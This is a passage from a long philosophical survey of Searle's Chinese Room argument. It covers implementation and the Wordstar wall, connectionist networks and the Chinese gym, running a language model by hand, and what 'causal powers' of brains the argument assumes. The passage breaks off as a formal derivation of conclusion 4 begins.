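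Whether the robot reply concedes that strong AI is false depends on what counts as an input or output. Searle defined strong AI as the thesis that any system has a mind if it runs the right program "with the right inputs and outputs". If these must be strings of symbols, the robot reply contradicts strong AI. If they can include light from a hamburger and the movement of an arm, the reply is a version of strong AI that the original room does not test.

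The causal theory, if true, also applies to brains. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain kept in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences, could not use the words "brain" and "vat" to refer to brains and vats, because it would have no contact with either. On this view, neither brain activity nor computation is sufficient for meaning by itself. Searle would be right that a program alone does not supply meaning, but the reason would not be specific to programs.

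The theory is more convincing about meaning than about understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, a photograph of Turing is about Turing even if the viewer thinks it shows someone else. But the photograph doesn't understand anything. Similarly, a robot's symbols could be about hamburgers without the robot understanding what they are about. Harnad, who thinks symbols need a connection to the senses, argued in 2012 that even a robot with such connections would lack the feeling of understanding. Defenders of the robot reply therefore need to say which connections would give a robot understanding as well as symbols that are about things. Fodor admitted that nobody knows, but finding out might require studying robots and children rather than neurons.

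### The wall that runs Wordstar

Critics who appeal to the running machine assume that there is a fact about which program it is running. Searle denied this in his 1990 address. He argued that a home computer contains no 0s or 1s, only physical states that people have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s. He cited Block, who described a computer that works using cats, mice and cheese, and Pylyshyn, who mentioned one made of trained pigeons. In his view, a computer can be made of such different things because it only needs states that someone can label, whereas a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect.

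Searle concluded that, on the standard definition, everything is a digital computer and any sufficiently complex object is running any program you like. By that definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. If the wall was big enough, it was also running any program that the brain runs. He also concluded that syntax is "not intrinsic to physics", since an object computes only relative to an observer who interprets its states, whereas a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone is watching.

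Chalmers, Block and Haugeland all replied that the wall is not running Wordstar. A program specifies what a system does with the input it actually receives, but it also specifies what the system *would* do with other inputs. A turnstile makes a simple example. It can be locked or unlocked, and it follows two rules:

- If someone inserts a coin, it becomes unlocked or stays unlocked.
- If someone pushes it, it becomes locked or stays locked.

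Suppose the turnstile starts locked and the inputs are coin, push, push, coin. It goes through the states locked, unlocked, locked, locked, unlocked. Now take five successive states of a wall, *w*₁ to *w*₅, and count *w*₁, *w*₃ and *w*₄ as "locked" and *w*₂ and *w*₅ as "unlocked". Under this labelling, the wall has gone through the same sequence as the turnstile.

But if the first input had been a push instead of a coin, the turnstile would have stayed locked. The wall would still have gone on to *w*₂, which we labelled "unlocked", because nothing that happens to the wall counts as a coin or a push. Four inputs of two kinds make sixteen possible sequences. The turnstile responds correctly to all of them, while the wall matches only the one we used to choose the labels. Wordstar has to respond correctly to every sequence of keys a person might press, and a wall doesn't respond to key presses.

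Haugeland added that a system must be able to write its symbols and retrieve them later, which rules out patterns that an observer merely picks out afterwards.

This answers Searle's first conclusion, and he had already partly accepted the point. He said that a tighter definition of computation, one that included causal relations between the program's states, would probably exclude the wall. But he thought his second conclusion would survive, because someone still has to assign a computational role to each state.

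The second conclusion is weaker than it looks. Although we choose to call one state of the turnstile "locked", whether a coin changes that state into another doesn't depend on our choice. Searle accepts something close to this. He says we could discover a pattern in his brain with the same structure as the text editor vi running on his computer, and insists only that it would not be *functioning* as a computation without an interpreter, just as a chair-shaped rock is not functioning as a chair until someone sits on it. A defender of strong AI can accept his use of the word "computation" and still say that the mind depends on the causal pattern.

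Searle also describes thermostats in two ways that seem to conflict. In 1990 he contrasted computers with thermostats, which he said are defined by their physical effects. In a 1997 exchange with Chalmers in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that something is a thermostat only to someone who can interpret or use it as one. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that a thermostat's effects are real and only its function is relative to a user, but then the same would be true of a computer.

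### What the later claim does to axiom 1

Searle called his claim about observers "separate and different" from the Chinese Room argument. In a 1995 exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he said the original argument had, if anything, "conceded too much to computationalism", because it took for granted that computers have syntax. The two claims are compatible, since Searle can hold that running a program is not a fact about the machine itself and that it would not be enough for a mind even if it were.

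Axiom 1 still holds as a definition of programs, because a program is a formal object even if nothing ever runs it. But the proof of conclusion 1 needs the stronger claim that running a program is a formal condition, which a system meets by going through the right steps. If an observer has to decide whether a system goes through those steps, no system meets the condition by itself.

Searle could then reach his conclusion with either of two shorter arguments. First, whether something has a mind doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but whether it runs a program does, so having a mind can't consist in running a program. Second, if a wall runs every program, no program is sufficient for a mind, because walls don't have minds. Neither argument uses the room or axiom 3, or mentions neurons. But the first depends on the claim that causal patterns need an interpreter to count as running a program,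 and the second depends on the wall, which Searle thought a better definition of computation would exclude.

The later claim also creates a problem for the Chinese Room argument. Searle infers that if he can run the program without understanding Chinese, no other computer understands Chinese just by running it. This inference requires that he and the computer are in fact running the same program. But in the 1990 address he says that a person who works through a program really is following rules, whereas an electronic computer "is not literally following any rules at all". Searle could answer that the computer then has even less than the man. It does have less conscious rule-following, but strong AI never relied on that. The man and the computer share the causal organisation that Chalmers, Block and Haugeland describe. Searle therefore does better to accept their account of implementation,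 but axiom 3 is then a claim about causal organisation, which he still has to defend.

### Logical and empirical strong AI

Once strong AI is about running machines, its defenders can agree with much of what Searle says. Searle concedes that it is logically possible for a computer to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, but adds that the consciousness would come from the hardware. Chalmers attributes it to functional organisation instead. In the 1997 exchange, he describes his functionalism as a "bridging law", by which systems with the same functional organisation have the same sort of conscious experience. He doesn't think this law is a logical truth, since he holds that even the complete physical structure of the world is logically consistent with the absence of consciousness. He can therefore accept conclusion 1 as a claim about logic, but he denies it as a claim about the laws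 of nature, partly because of an argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips.

The Chinese Room argument does not apply to this view, and Searle used other arguments against it. He said "functional organization" and "information" exist only relative to observers, so they cannot explain why anything is conscious. If the turnstile example is right, that objection fails, and Chalmers's law is a hypothesis that could be true or false of our world.

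Simon and Eisenstadt also try to limit what the argument refutes, by distinguishing logical from empirical strong AI. They give up the logical thesis, that passing the Turing test guarantees understanding. But Searle attacked a slightly different claim, that running the right program guarantees understanding. Someone could deny that Block's machine, which relies on a list of ready-made replies, understands anything, and still insist that a better program would have to understand.

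Their case for the empirical thesis also relies on more than programs. They say that understanding a word means having an intension for it, which is whatever determines what the word applies to. In a version of the robot reply, they argue that certain programs learn intensions by associating words with the things those words denote, "as detected through sensory stimuli".

It is surprisingly hard to find anyone who has defended strong AI as a logical truth. The table gives some of the clearest statements. Those of Fodor, Dennett, Kurzweil, and Simon and Eisenstadt appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia, and Chalmers's comes from his 1997 letter.

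| Writer | Claim | Is running the right program logically sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor, 1980 | Running the brain's program "is not, in and of itself, sufficient" for its beliefs | No |
| Dennett, 1987 | Programming "is precisely what could give something a mind" | He says "could", not "must" |
| Chalmers, 1997 | A bridging law connects organisation with experience | No, the connection is a law of nature |
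| Kurzweil, 2002 | A system that displays the capacity to understand Chinese "would have to, indeed, understand Chinese" | He says "would have to", but because of the behaviour |
| Simon and Eisenstadt, 2002 | The evidence that some computers understand is overwhelming | They give up the logical thesis |

Earlier statements are bolder but don't fill the gap. The article *Chinese room* traces claims about "machines that think" to Simon in 1955, but saying that some machines think doesn't imply that everything running the same program must. Schank wrote in 1978 that his program SAM understood stories, but he explained that by "understand" he meant that it could build a linked causal chain representing what took place. Running SAM is logically sufficient for understanding in that sense, but only because Schank defined the word that way. By 2015 he was saying that no computer can understand what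 you tell it.

Dennett and Searle disagreed about who believed in strong AI. In their 1995 exchange, Dennett wrote that it "is not dead" and counted himself, the Churchlands, the biologists Francis Crick and Gerald Edelman and "hundreds of others" among the people working on it. Searle replied that Crick and Edelman had confirmed to him that they disagreed with Dennett. He said that some experts in computational neuroscience, whom he did not name, do believe in strong AI, but that nobody has to believe it to build computer models of the brain. Dennett was using the term for a research programme, while Searle was using it for the thesis that having a mind is just having the right program.

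The computer scientist William Rapaport comes closest to defending the view Searle attacks. He has long argued for a "syntactic semantics", in which understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure that links words to concepts that are themselves represented syntactically. This contradicts axiom 3. But even Rapaport's view makes better sense as a theory of what understanding is, like the theory that water is H₂O, than as a claim about what the word means. Searle's own definition of strong AI also fits this reading, since under it computers with the right program must think "because that is all there is to thinking".

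Searle left part of this question to research. In 1980 he called it "an empirical possibility" that a program is part of what happens when a person understands a story, though he saw no reason to believe it. In the 1997 exchange he said that an account of consciousness would have to begin with synapses and peptides, but that scientists might later discover "more general principles that permit us to abstract away from the biology". If those principles concerned only how a system's parts affect one another, a program could specify them, and in our world running that program would be enough for consciousness.

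## Whether a different computing architecture escapes the argument

If having a mind depends on how the parts of a running machine affect one another, one kind of machine might understand Chinese while another does not. Searle denied in 1980 that the kind of machine mattered, because he meant his argument to apply to any program. By 1990, many researchers had turned to machines that worked quite differently from Schank's, and critics argued that the Chinese Room did not apply to these machines.

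### Networks that transform vectors

These machines were connectionist networks, which consist of many simple units working in parallel and are loosely modelled on neurons. The units send signals to each other along connections whose strengths are called weights. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of the connection and adds up the results, and the total determines how active it becomes. Suppose each signal has a value of 1, and a unit with three incoming connections, weighted 1, 2 and −2, switches on when its total reaches 3. If only the first two signals arrive, the total is 3 and the unit switches on. If all three arrive, the total is 1 and it stays off.

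Churchland and Churchland describe a simple network with three layers. The activity levels of the input units form a list of numbers, or vector. One set of weights turns this vector into a second one in the middle layer, and another set turns that into a third in the output layer. Researchers give the network examples of inputs with the correct outputs, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the network produces those outputs, so nobody has to write rules for getting from input to output. Copeland mentions a well-known network that took the root forms of English verbs and produced their past tenses. Information about past tenses was spread over all its connections.

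The Churchlands conclude that such a network does not work by manipulating symbols according to "structure-sensitive" rules, which apply depending on how the symbols are arranged. It might learn to manipulate symbols, as a child learns long division, but this would be one skill among many. They take Searle's argument to be about machines that work by such rules, so they think it would not apply to networks even if it were sound.

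The philosopher Andy Clark took a similar position in his 1991 book *Microcognition*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought a network might know something about them, because it has the flexible inner structure that matters in brains. In this view, which he called "microfunctionalism", he still defined mental states by their causal roles, but he looked for those roles among small, network-like units rather than sentence-like symbols.

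Whether networks escape the argument depends on what counts as a symbol. The Churchlands mean items that a machine combines by grammar-like rules, while Searle means anything a machine handles by its form alone. A digital computer stores a unit's activity as a string of 0s and 1s and multiplies it by a weight without using information about what the unit stands for. A network that runs on a digital computer is therefore formal in Searle's sense, and axiom 1 (programs are formal) applies to it.

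A network could also be a physical device whose parts vary continuously, as a neuron's firing rate does, and such a device need not run a program. It would escape Searle's argument, but it would not support strong AI, because its success would not show that running a program is enough for a mind. Searle had no objection to such devices, since he never denied that people might build a thinking machine.

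### Whatever a parallel machine can compute

Searle gave two answers to the Churchlands. The first is that a serial machine, which takes one step at a time, can compute any function that a parallel machine can. He pointed out that researchers usually ran their networks as programs on ordinary serial computers. The man in the room can do whatever a serial computer does, so he can do the network's computations. Searle says that if doing them isn't enough for the man to understand Chinese, it isn't enough for the network either.

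Searle is right about which functions the machines can compute. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, which works serially, can compute any function that a person could work out by following a rote procedure. But two systems compute the same function if they give the same output for every input, whatever method they use. Suppose two pupils add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The first adds them one at a time, and the second multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and their methods would agree for any other final number, but only the second pupil uses the pattern in the series.

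Searle cannot assume that if two systems compute the same function, either both understand or neither does, because his thought experiment depends on denying this. The man and a native speaker answer the same questions equally well, and Searle says that only the native speaker understands Chinese. Similarly, a network could understand Chinese even if the man computing the same function does not.

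Searle could reply that the man does more than match the network's answers, since he works through every change in every unit. Copeland objects that the man is then only simulating the network. Searle often warns against confusing a simulation with the real thing, because a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. He rejects this pattern of reasoning:

- The man is simulating the network.
- The network understands Chinese.
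- Therefore the man understands Chinese.

But his own argument against networks has a closely related pattern:

- The man is simulating the network.
- The man does not understand Chinese.
- Therefore the network does not understand Chinese.

Copeland points out that the two patterns are valid or invalid together. If the man could simulate the network while lacking its understanding, both fail. The original room does not have this problem, because the man in it manipulates symbols by rules himself rather than simulating something that does.

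Copeland allows an exception for a simulation exact enough to be the same computational process as the original. Searle therefore needs to show that the man's simulation is this exact. The man calculates one after another the values of units that are active at the same time in the network. This difference might not affect understanding, but getting the same answers by both methods doesn't show that.

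Sprevak (2007) makes a related objection in *Chinese Rooms and Program Portability*. He says Searle wrongly assumes that the room can run any program, and that the Church–Turing thesis, on which Searle relies, doesn't support this assumption. Understanding might therefore still consist in running a program that the room cannot run. Filipovic (2017) observes in *Chinese room and program identity* that Sprevak is unusual among the critics in agreeing with Searle that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

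Phones and laptops illustrate the difference between functions and programs. A program written for a phone generally won't run on a laptop unless the laptop first runs another program that imitates the phone. The laptop can then produce the same results, but by a different series of steps. Sprevak's objection still leaves defenders of strong AI to explain why a program that the room can only imitate would produce understanding when the programs it can run do not. They also have to give up some of the original appeal of strong AI, which was that almost any material and machinery would do.

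In *We should only look for the Computational Mind*, an unpublished preprint, Petters and Jung (2024) suggest that features such as interacting with the world, doing several things at once, and working in real time might affect whether the argument applies. None of these features lets a machine compute a function that a Turing machine cannot, but Petters and Jung think they let it do things that a Turing machine cannot represent. They compare the Church–Turing thesis to a law about bricks, which would not make all houses equivalent. They think the Chinese Room argument applies to machines that receive all their input at the start and to some, but not all, richer systems.

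The room already has some of these features. The people outside can choose their next question based on the last answer, and the man could respond to a bell that interrupts his work. He can't do several things at once or keep up with a fast machine. But Petters and Jung would still have to show that a machine with these abilities gains understanding and not just speed or flexibility.

### Whether a brain does anything a Turing machine cannot

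Searle's equivalence claim holds for artificial networks that already run on digital computers, but it is disputed for brains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland denied in 2002 that connectionism implies that a room of people could simulate the brain.

The Church–Turing thesis doesn't imply this either. It covers functions that someone could work out by rote, and it doesn't say that everything a physical system does is such a function. The Churchlands make a further assumption when they say that a suitable machine could compute whatever function governs a conscious person's behaviour. They call this function "presumably effective", meaning that a rote procedure for it presumably exists. They also say that neurons are analogue, with firing rates that vary continuously. A computer can approximate a continuous quantity, often very closely, but whether an approximation captures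 everything relevant in the brain is a question for physics and physiology.

Whether all essential brain processes are computable would not affect conclusion 1 (programs are not sufficient for minds). If some essential process is not computable, no program can reproduce it, which would count against strong AI. If all of them are computable, a program could reproduce them, but Searle would still say that someone could run it without understanding. The question would matter to people who want to answer Searle by simulating a brain.

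### Is the man running the program at all?

In 1980 Fodor had said that the man might be the wrong kind of causal link between the symbols and the world. In 1991, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he made a more radical objection, that the man was not running the program. Fodor held that a system runs a program only if its symbols directly cause what happens next. In the room, a symbol has an effect only because the man looks at it and follows the rule for it. Fodor concluded that we cannot learn from the room whether a machine that went through the same process as a Chinese speaker's brain could speak Chinese.

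Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms, and complained that Fodor offered no argument for it. The history of computing supports Searle. "Computer" was once a job title, and during the Second World War Turing wrote programs in English for human computers who did not need to know what the programs were for. It would be odd to say that these people never ran the programs. In an electronic computer, circuits also come between symbol and effect. The man might get bored and stop, which Fodor could cite as a difference, but a computer also stops if someone unplugs it.

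Fodor therefore needs a better reason for excluding people from his definition of running a program. But his complaint that the man's process might differ from the brain's doesn't depend on that definition. Copeland's distinction between a network and its simulation supports the same complaint without implying that human computers ran no programs.

### The Chinese gym

In his second answer to the Churchlands, Searle changes the thought experiment to suit their machines. He imagines a gym full of men who speak only English and who carry out the operations of the units and connections in a network. Together they give correct answers to Chinese questions, but Searle says that the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean.

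Other philosophers had already imagined crowds doing the work of a brain. In 1978 Block described the population of China telephoning one another from lists, so that the pattern of calls matched the firing of someone's neurons. Copeland suggests that the men in the gym could pass green tokens for signals that excite a unit and red tokens for those that inhibit it, with the number of tokens representing the weight of the connection. Each man would have a list showing whom to give tokens to and how many, and would change it during training when the trainer shouted instructions.

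The Churchlands calculate how many people the gym would need to simulate a brain. They assume that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with an average of more than 10³ connections each, and assign one person to each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" to each connection. This requires at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They also make the part–whole objection that a brain can understand English although none of its neurons does.

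If someone assembled this enormous crowd and connected it exactly like a brain, the Churchlands would expect it to think. They admit they might be wrong, since their theory of how brains work might be false, but they say there is no a priori guarantee that the crowd could not think. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later said much the same about a hundred trillion people simulating a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought the system would certainly know Chinese, and that we could not say it wasn't conscious.

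Searle concedes that a big enough gym might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, as they do in whole brains. But he insists that this would have "nothing to do with computation", because a serial machine could do the same computations. His gym argument against networks therefore depends on the claim that a serial machine can compute the same functions. Connectionists think that what matters is the pattern of activity among the units, which the gym reproduces and a single man with a pencil does not.

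### The brain simulator and the water pipes

Before the dispute about networks, some of Searle's critics had proposed copying the brain. According to the brain simulator reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley and MIT, a program could simulate every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. Supporters of the reply argue that if the machine does the same as the brain at every synapse, anyone who denies that the machine understands the story must also deny that the Chinese speaker does.

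Searle found this an odd thing for a supporter of strong AI to say. He had thought the whole idea of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without knowing how the brain works, much as we can understand a program without studying the hardware. He was right about some of his opponents, but a functionalist could reply, as Clark later did, that the relevant causal roles turn out to be very fine-grained. Such a functionalist would need neuroscience to find the right program, but could still hold that anything running it would have a mind.

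Searle's main answer is another thought experiment. The man now operates a system of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When he receives Chinese symbols, he looks up in an English program which valves to open and close. After all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone objects that the man and the pipes together understand it, he replies that the man could in principle imagine the whole system and do all the firings in his head.

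The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the pipes change the argument in an important way. In the original room, the man did everything himself, and Searle's evidence was that he still didn't understand Chinese. The man with the pipes only turns valves, so we wouldn't expect him to learn Chinese even if the system understood it perfectly. Our verdict that the system doesn't understand Chinese now depends on the feeling that plumbing cannot understand anything.

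The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling in the early eighteenth century. He imagined a thinking machine large enough to walk around inside, like a mill. A visitor would see only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a visitor to an enlarged brain would see only squirts of neurotransmitter, and nothing to explain conscious experience either. If failing to see understanding were good evidence that there is none, it would be evidence that brains lack understanding as well as pipes.

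Searle also says that the simulator copies "the wrong things about the brain", because it copies the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's ability to produce intentional states. This would explain why the pipes don't understand, if they don't, but it assumes that the brain's ability depends on something other than the pattern, a claim rejected by supporters of the brain simulator reply.

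The different thought experiments leave Searle with a problem, which the table sets out for a network whose units all work in parallel.

| Thought experiment | Are the network's units active in parallel? | Does one person do all the work? |
|---|---|---|
| The room, with rules on paper or memorised | No, the man works out their activity step by step | Yes |
| The Chinese gym | Yes, if it is big enough | No |
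| The water pipes | They can be, if water flows through many pipes at once | No, the man only works the valves |

Searle needs a case similar enough to the network that a failure to understand in one counts against the other. The case must also include a person whose lack of understanding is evidence about the whole system. The man in the room best meets this second requirement because he does all the work, but his process differs from the network's. The gym and the pipes are closer to the network, but the people in them see only a small part of the work. If the man carried out the network's firings in his imagination, he would again do all the work, but he would have to do it step by step.

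### Slow thinkers

A person with a pencil is also much slower than either a brain or a computer. In his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", Dennett argues that speed matters because a creature that can't work out what is relevant in its changing surroundings fast enough to look after itself isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

If Dennett is right, architecture matters because it affects speed. The Churchlands report that computer simulations of tasks such as recognising objects took far longer than the brain takes, although signals travel roughly a million times faster in a computer. In a parallel network, a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. In the same year, Dennett wrote that it was "empirically unlikely" that the right sorts of programs could run on anything but organic human brains. This is a prediction about engineering, compatible with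 his view that programming could give something a mind.

Maudlin, who thinks speed is not essential, has the better case about understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia says, if we met aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. Dennett's account also makes intelligence depend on how fast the surroundings change. The people outside the room can wait as long as they like for an answer, so the room is fast enough for them.

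Defenders of strong AI could instead include timing among "the right inputs and outputs". A robot catching a ball must move its arm within a second or so, and a man working from a rule book would be too slow. But adding timing doesn't help with a written conversation, because two people can understand each other's letters even if the post takes months.

### A language model by hand

The language models that became widely known in late 2022 are also networks with learned weights. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts them with Schank's program, whose programmers built its knowledge by hand and were rarely surprised by its short answers. A language model learns from vast amounts of text and can produce paragraphs its makers did not expect.

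Suppose a man runs a small language model with 7 billion weights by hand. To produce one token, the model uses nearly every weight once, and each use takes a multiplication and an addition. That is about 14 billion operations, leaving aside some smaller tasks. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so at one operation a second without stopping, he would need about 440 years to produce one token and about 44,000 years to produce a reply of 100 tokens.

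Most of these operations don't have to wait for one another. If 7 billion people each handled one weight, they might produce a token in hours, not counting the time spent passing numbers around. They would get the same result as the man, because they would do the same arithmetic in a different order.

The Churchlands' reply to Searle is weaker for a model like this than for a physical network. The model consists of stored numbers and a program for using them, and it normally runs on digital chips. A man who does the arithmetic by hand is therefore running the same kind of program as the chips, not simulating a device that works differently. This makes Copeland's objection about simulation much weaker here, although he could still say that the man is only part of the system.

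The man's instructions would also look very different from Schank's. A reader who knew Chinese could find the restaurant script among the papers in Searle's original room. The man running the language model would have billions of numbers, none of them labelled "hamburger" or "restaurant". Someone would have converted the questions into numbers too, so he wouldn't see any Chinese characters. We would expect him to learn no Chinese from this, so his ignorance is even weaker evidence about the system than it was in 1980.

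The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports ChatGPT's answers to the question in 2024. ChatGPT first replied that it understood English words, and later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning. Neither answer is good evidence of whether it understands, because a language model learns to talk about understanding through the same kind of training that teaches it to talk about anything else. It could produce either answer whether or not it understood.

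### Does it matter that nobody could do it?

In 2001 Damper dismissed the Chinese Room partly because a program that could pass the Turing test in Chinese was so far beyond existing technology as to be science fiction. Programs that converse fluently in Chinese are now commonplace, so the only part of the story that still seems fanciful is a man running one by hand.

As Hauser conceded, practical limits like the man's slowness matter only if Searle wants a counterexample that obeys the actual laws of nature. Searle could get one by replacing the man with generations of clerks working in shifts. But then he would again lack a single person who does all the work and can report not understanding Chinese.

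Copeland has a different worry about stipulating such things. He says that a world in which a crowd of people could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections would be so unlike ours that he has no firm intuitions about it. The same worry applies to a man who has memorised 7 billion weights and can hold a conversation by computing with them in his head.

It applies much less to a man who works on paper. Each of his steps is ordinary arithmetic, and we know from experience that people can multiply and add without learning what the numbers stand for. It is hard to see how doing 14 billion of these steps would teach him the Chinese word for "hamburger".

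## What the argument needs to assume about brains

Searle also wanted to say something about how brains produce minds, so he added axiom 4, "Brains cause minds", and used it to reach conclusions 2 to 4. Because axiom 4 is an empirical claim, these conclusions need some evidence about the brain. How much evidence they need depends mostly on what Searle means by the brain's "causal powers".

### Thirst and the evidence for axiom 4

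Searle admits that science is largely ignorant of how brains produce mental states. But he says that where we have some understanding, as with pain, vision, smell and thirst, we find specific biological processes. In his most detailed example, the peptide angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, which causes thirst. He calls this causation "bottom up" because events in cells produce effects in the mind. He then generalises that, as far as we know, specific neurons firing in specific arrangements cause every mental event, including memories of childhood and thoughts about mathematical theorems.

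Physiologists can test the claim about thirst by intervening. When they inject angiotensin II into the brains of rats that have already drunk their fill, the rats start drinking again. Nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the concept of thirst, so Searle clearly relies on observation here. It is less clear how much the example proves, because "Brains cause minds" could mean at least three things:

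- Some brain processes are enough to produce mental states.
- Brain processes produce all the mental states we know of.
- Only processes with the brain's chemistry could produce mental states.

In 1980 Searle wrote that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality, and in 1990 he wrote that brain processes cause all mental phenomena. Thirst is good evidence that some brain processes produce mental states, and modest evidence that they produce all of them. It is not evidence that only the brain's chemistry can produce them. Angiotensin II causes thirst by making certain neurons fire. If another substance made the same neurons fire in the same way, nothing in the example suggests that the person would feel less thirsty. Functionalists can therefore accept the example and add that something else could play angiotensin II's role in another creature.

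Some of Searle's first critics rejected even the weaker readings. The neuroscientist John Eccles believed that an immaterial mind interacts with the brain, so he did not think the brain produces a mind by itself. He still welcomed the attack on strong AI in a commentary on the 1980 article, and Searle agreed that his arguments against it were consistent with Eccles's dualism. Eccles could therefore accept conclusion 1 while rejecting axiom 4.

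Fodor and Dennett objected for a different reason. They thought events inside the brain are not enough to give a thought its content, because content also depends on outside causes. Searle answered with the example of seeing a tree. Light from the tree sets off neural firings, which cause a visual experience. If something else set off the same firings when no tree was there, he would have the same experience but would be hallucinating. He concluded that the brain's operation is enough for the experience and its content, and that the tree affects only whether the experience is accurate.

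Neuroscience supports part of this, since surgeons can make patients see flashes of light by stimulating the visual cortex. But no operation could show whether an experience would be *of a tree* in someone who had never had any contact with trees. The answer depends on what gives experiences their content, which Searle and the causal theorists of meaning disagree about. So even axiom 4 goes beyond what scientists have found.

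### What an artificial mind would need

According to conclusion 2, any other system that could cause minds would need causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Searle's comparison with electric and petrol engines makes this look harmless, because engineers can measure an engine's power without knowing how it works. Requiring an electric motor to match a petrol engine's power is quite different from requiring it to burn petrol.

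"Causal powers" could likewise mean the power to produce minds, by whatever means, or the particular biological powers that brains use to produce them. In the first sense, conclusion 2 is trivial, as Searle says, because anything that produces minds has the power to do so, and brains have that power too. The only fact needed from observation is that brains produce minds. If hearts produced minds instead, the same reasoning would show that other systems need powers equivalent to those of hearts.

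If conclusion 2 concerns particular biological powers, it does not follow from axiom 4. We can know how one thing produces an effect without knowing what everything else would need to produce it. Birds, for example, fly by flapping feathered wings, but aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping.

Even the trivial version needs a small correction, because a system that produced only thirst might need less power than a whole human brain has, just as a moped needs less power than a lorry. Searle's comparison allows for this because it is about driving a car *as fast*, but his conclusion omits that qualification.

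Churchland and Churchland argue that Searle must mean only the brain's powers that are relevant to conscious intelligence. Brains also smell bad when they rot, harbour slow viruses such as kuru, and stain yellow with horseradish peroxidase, an enzyme that anatomists use to trace neurons. Requiring all of this from an artificial mind would be like requiring an aircraft to lay eggs. The Churchlands say that which powers are relevant is "an empirical matter, to be tried and tested". They think Searle hints that a machine would have to copy every level of the brain, including its biochemistry, and they call this requirement almost surely too strong.

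The Churchlands cite an artificial retina and an artificial cochlea (the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals), which Carver Mead and his colleagues built at the California Institute of Technology. The circuits follow the known anatomy and physiology of a cat's retina and a barn owl's cochlea. They contain no neurochemicals, but they respond in real time to real light and sound, and their output closely resembles that of the natural organs. The Churchlands admit that the artificial retina doesn't see anything, since it has no thalamus or cortex to send its output to.

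Mead's chips show that some of the work of a nervous system doesn't require the usual chemistry, but not whether thinking does. They also don't support strong AI, because an analogue circuit that responds to light is not a computer running a simulation of a retina. Searle could accept everything the Churchlands say about them. In his 1980 reply to his commentators, he wrote that it is an empirical question whether a given machine has powers equivalent to the brain's. His argument against strong AI was only that running a program does not guarantee those powers.

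### Whether conclusion 3 changes the meaning

In conclusion 3, Searle claims that an artefact with mental phenomena would have to duplicate "the specific causal powers of brains", and that it could not do this just by running a formal program. The word "specific" did not appear in conclusion 2. Shortly before, Searle had written that the brain's "specific biochemical properties" enable it to cause consciousness, so a reader could easily think that an artificial brain would need those properties too.

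The table shows what happens to each half under the two meanings of "causal powers".

| | The power to produce minds, by whatever means | Particular biological powers |
|---|---|---|
| An artefact with a mind must have them | Trivially true | Nobody has shown this |
| Running a program is not enough to provide them | Open to dispute, and depends on conclusion 1 | Obviously true, since no program guarantees that a machine contains angiotensin II |

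It would be a fallacy to argue against strong AI that computers can't have minds because an artificial mind must have the brain's powers and computers lack the brain's chemistry. This argument changes the meaning of "powers" halfway through. The first premise is obvious only if "powers" means the ability to produce a mind, and the second only if it means the brain's chemistry.

If "causal powers" always means the power to produce minds in Searle's derivation, conclusion 3 places no restriction on what an artificial brain could be made of. Just before stating it, Searle says that conclusion 2 leaves the mechanism open, that non-biological systems might think, and that a system made of silicon or beer cans would need the "relevant" capacities. He also derives conclusion 3's claim about programs from conclusion 1, not from the chemistry of the brain.

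Searle was less careful in 1980, when he argued that one could run a program on stones, toilet paper, wind or water pipes, and that these are "the wrong kind of stuff" to have intentionality. He was using a claim about materials to support the claim that programs are not sufficient for intentionality. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, in another of the 1980 commentaries, asked what the right kind of stuff was supposed to be, suggesting cells, protein molecules and carbon atoms as candidates. He also pointed out that the man who has memorised the program is made of the right stuff but still doesn't understand Chinese.

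Searle can accept Pylyshyn's observation that a human being runs the program in the room, because the right material could be necessary for understanding without being enough. The observation even helps him, since it means nobody can blame the lack of understanding on the material. Unlike the example of the toilet-paper computer, the room therefore needs no assumption about which materials can have minds. Searle told Pylyshyn that toilet paper and water pipes evidently lack the necessary powers, but that this was "an empirical claim on my part".

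Searle also accused supporters of strong AI of dualism. In 1980 he argued that their project is hopeless unless the mind is conceptually and empirically independent of the brain, because programs are independent of any particular hardware. If he were right, axiom 4 would count directly against strong AI. But something that doesn't need any particular material can still need some material. A clock can use a spring, a quartz crystal or a falling weight, and it keeps time by physical means in each case. Similarly, Searle's own suggestion that Martians might think with different stuff doesn't make him a dualist.

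### Conclusion 4 and the laws of nature

Conclusion 4 is that brains cannot produce mental phenomena solely by running a program. Searle called the 1980 version a strict logical consequence of his first two propositions, but whether it follows depends on what "sufficient" means.

If brains cause minds, then some feature of brains is enough for a mind, given the laws of nature. Call this feature F, and let □ₙ mean "necessarily, given the laws of nature". As before, Rx means that x runs program P, and Mx that x has a mind. The reasoning is then:

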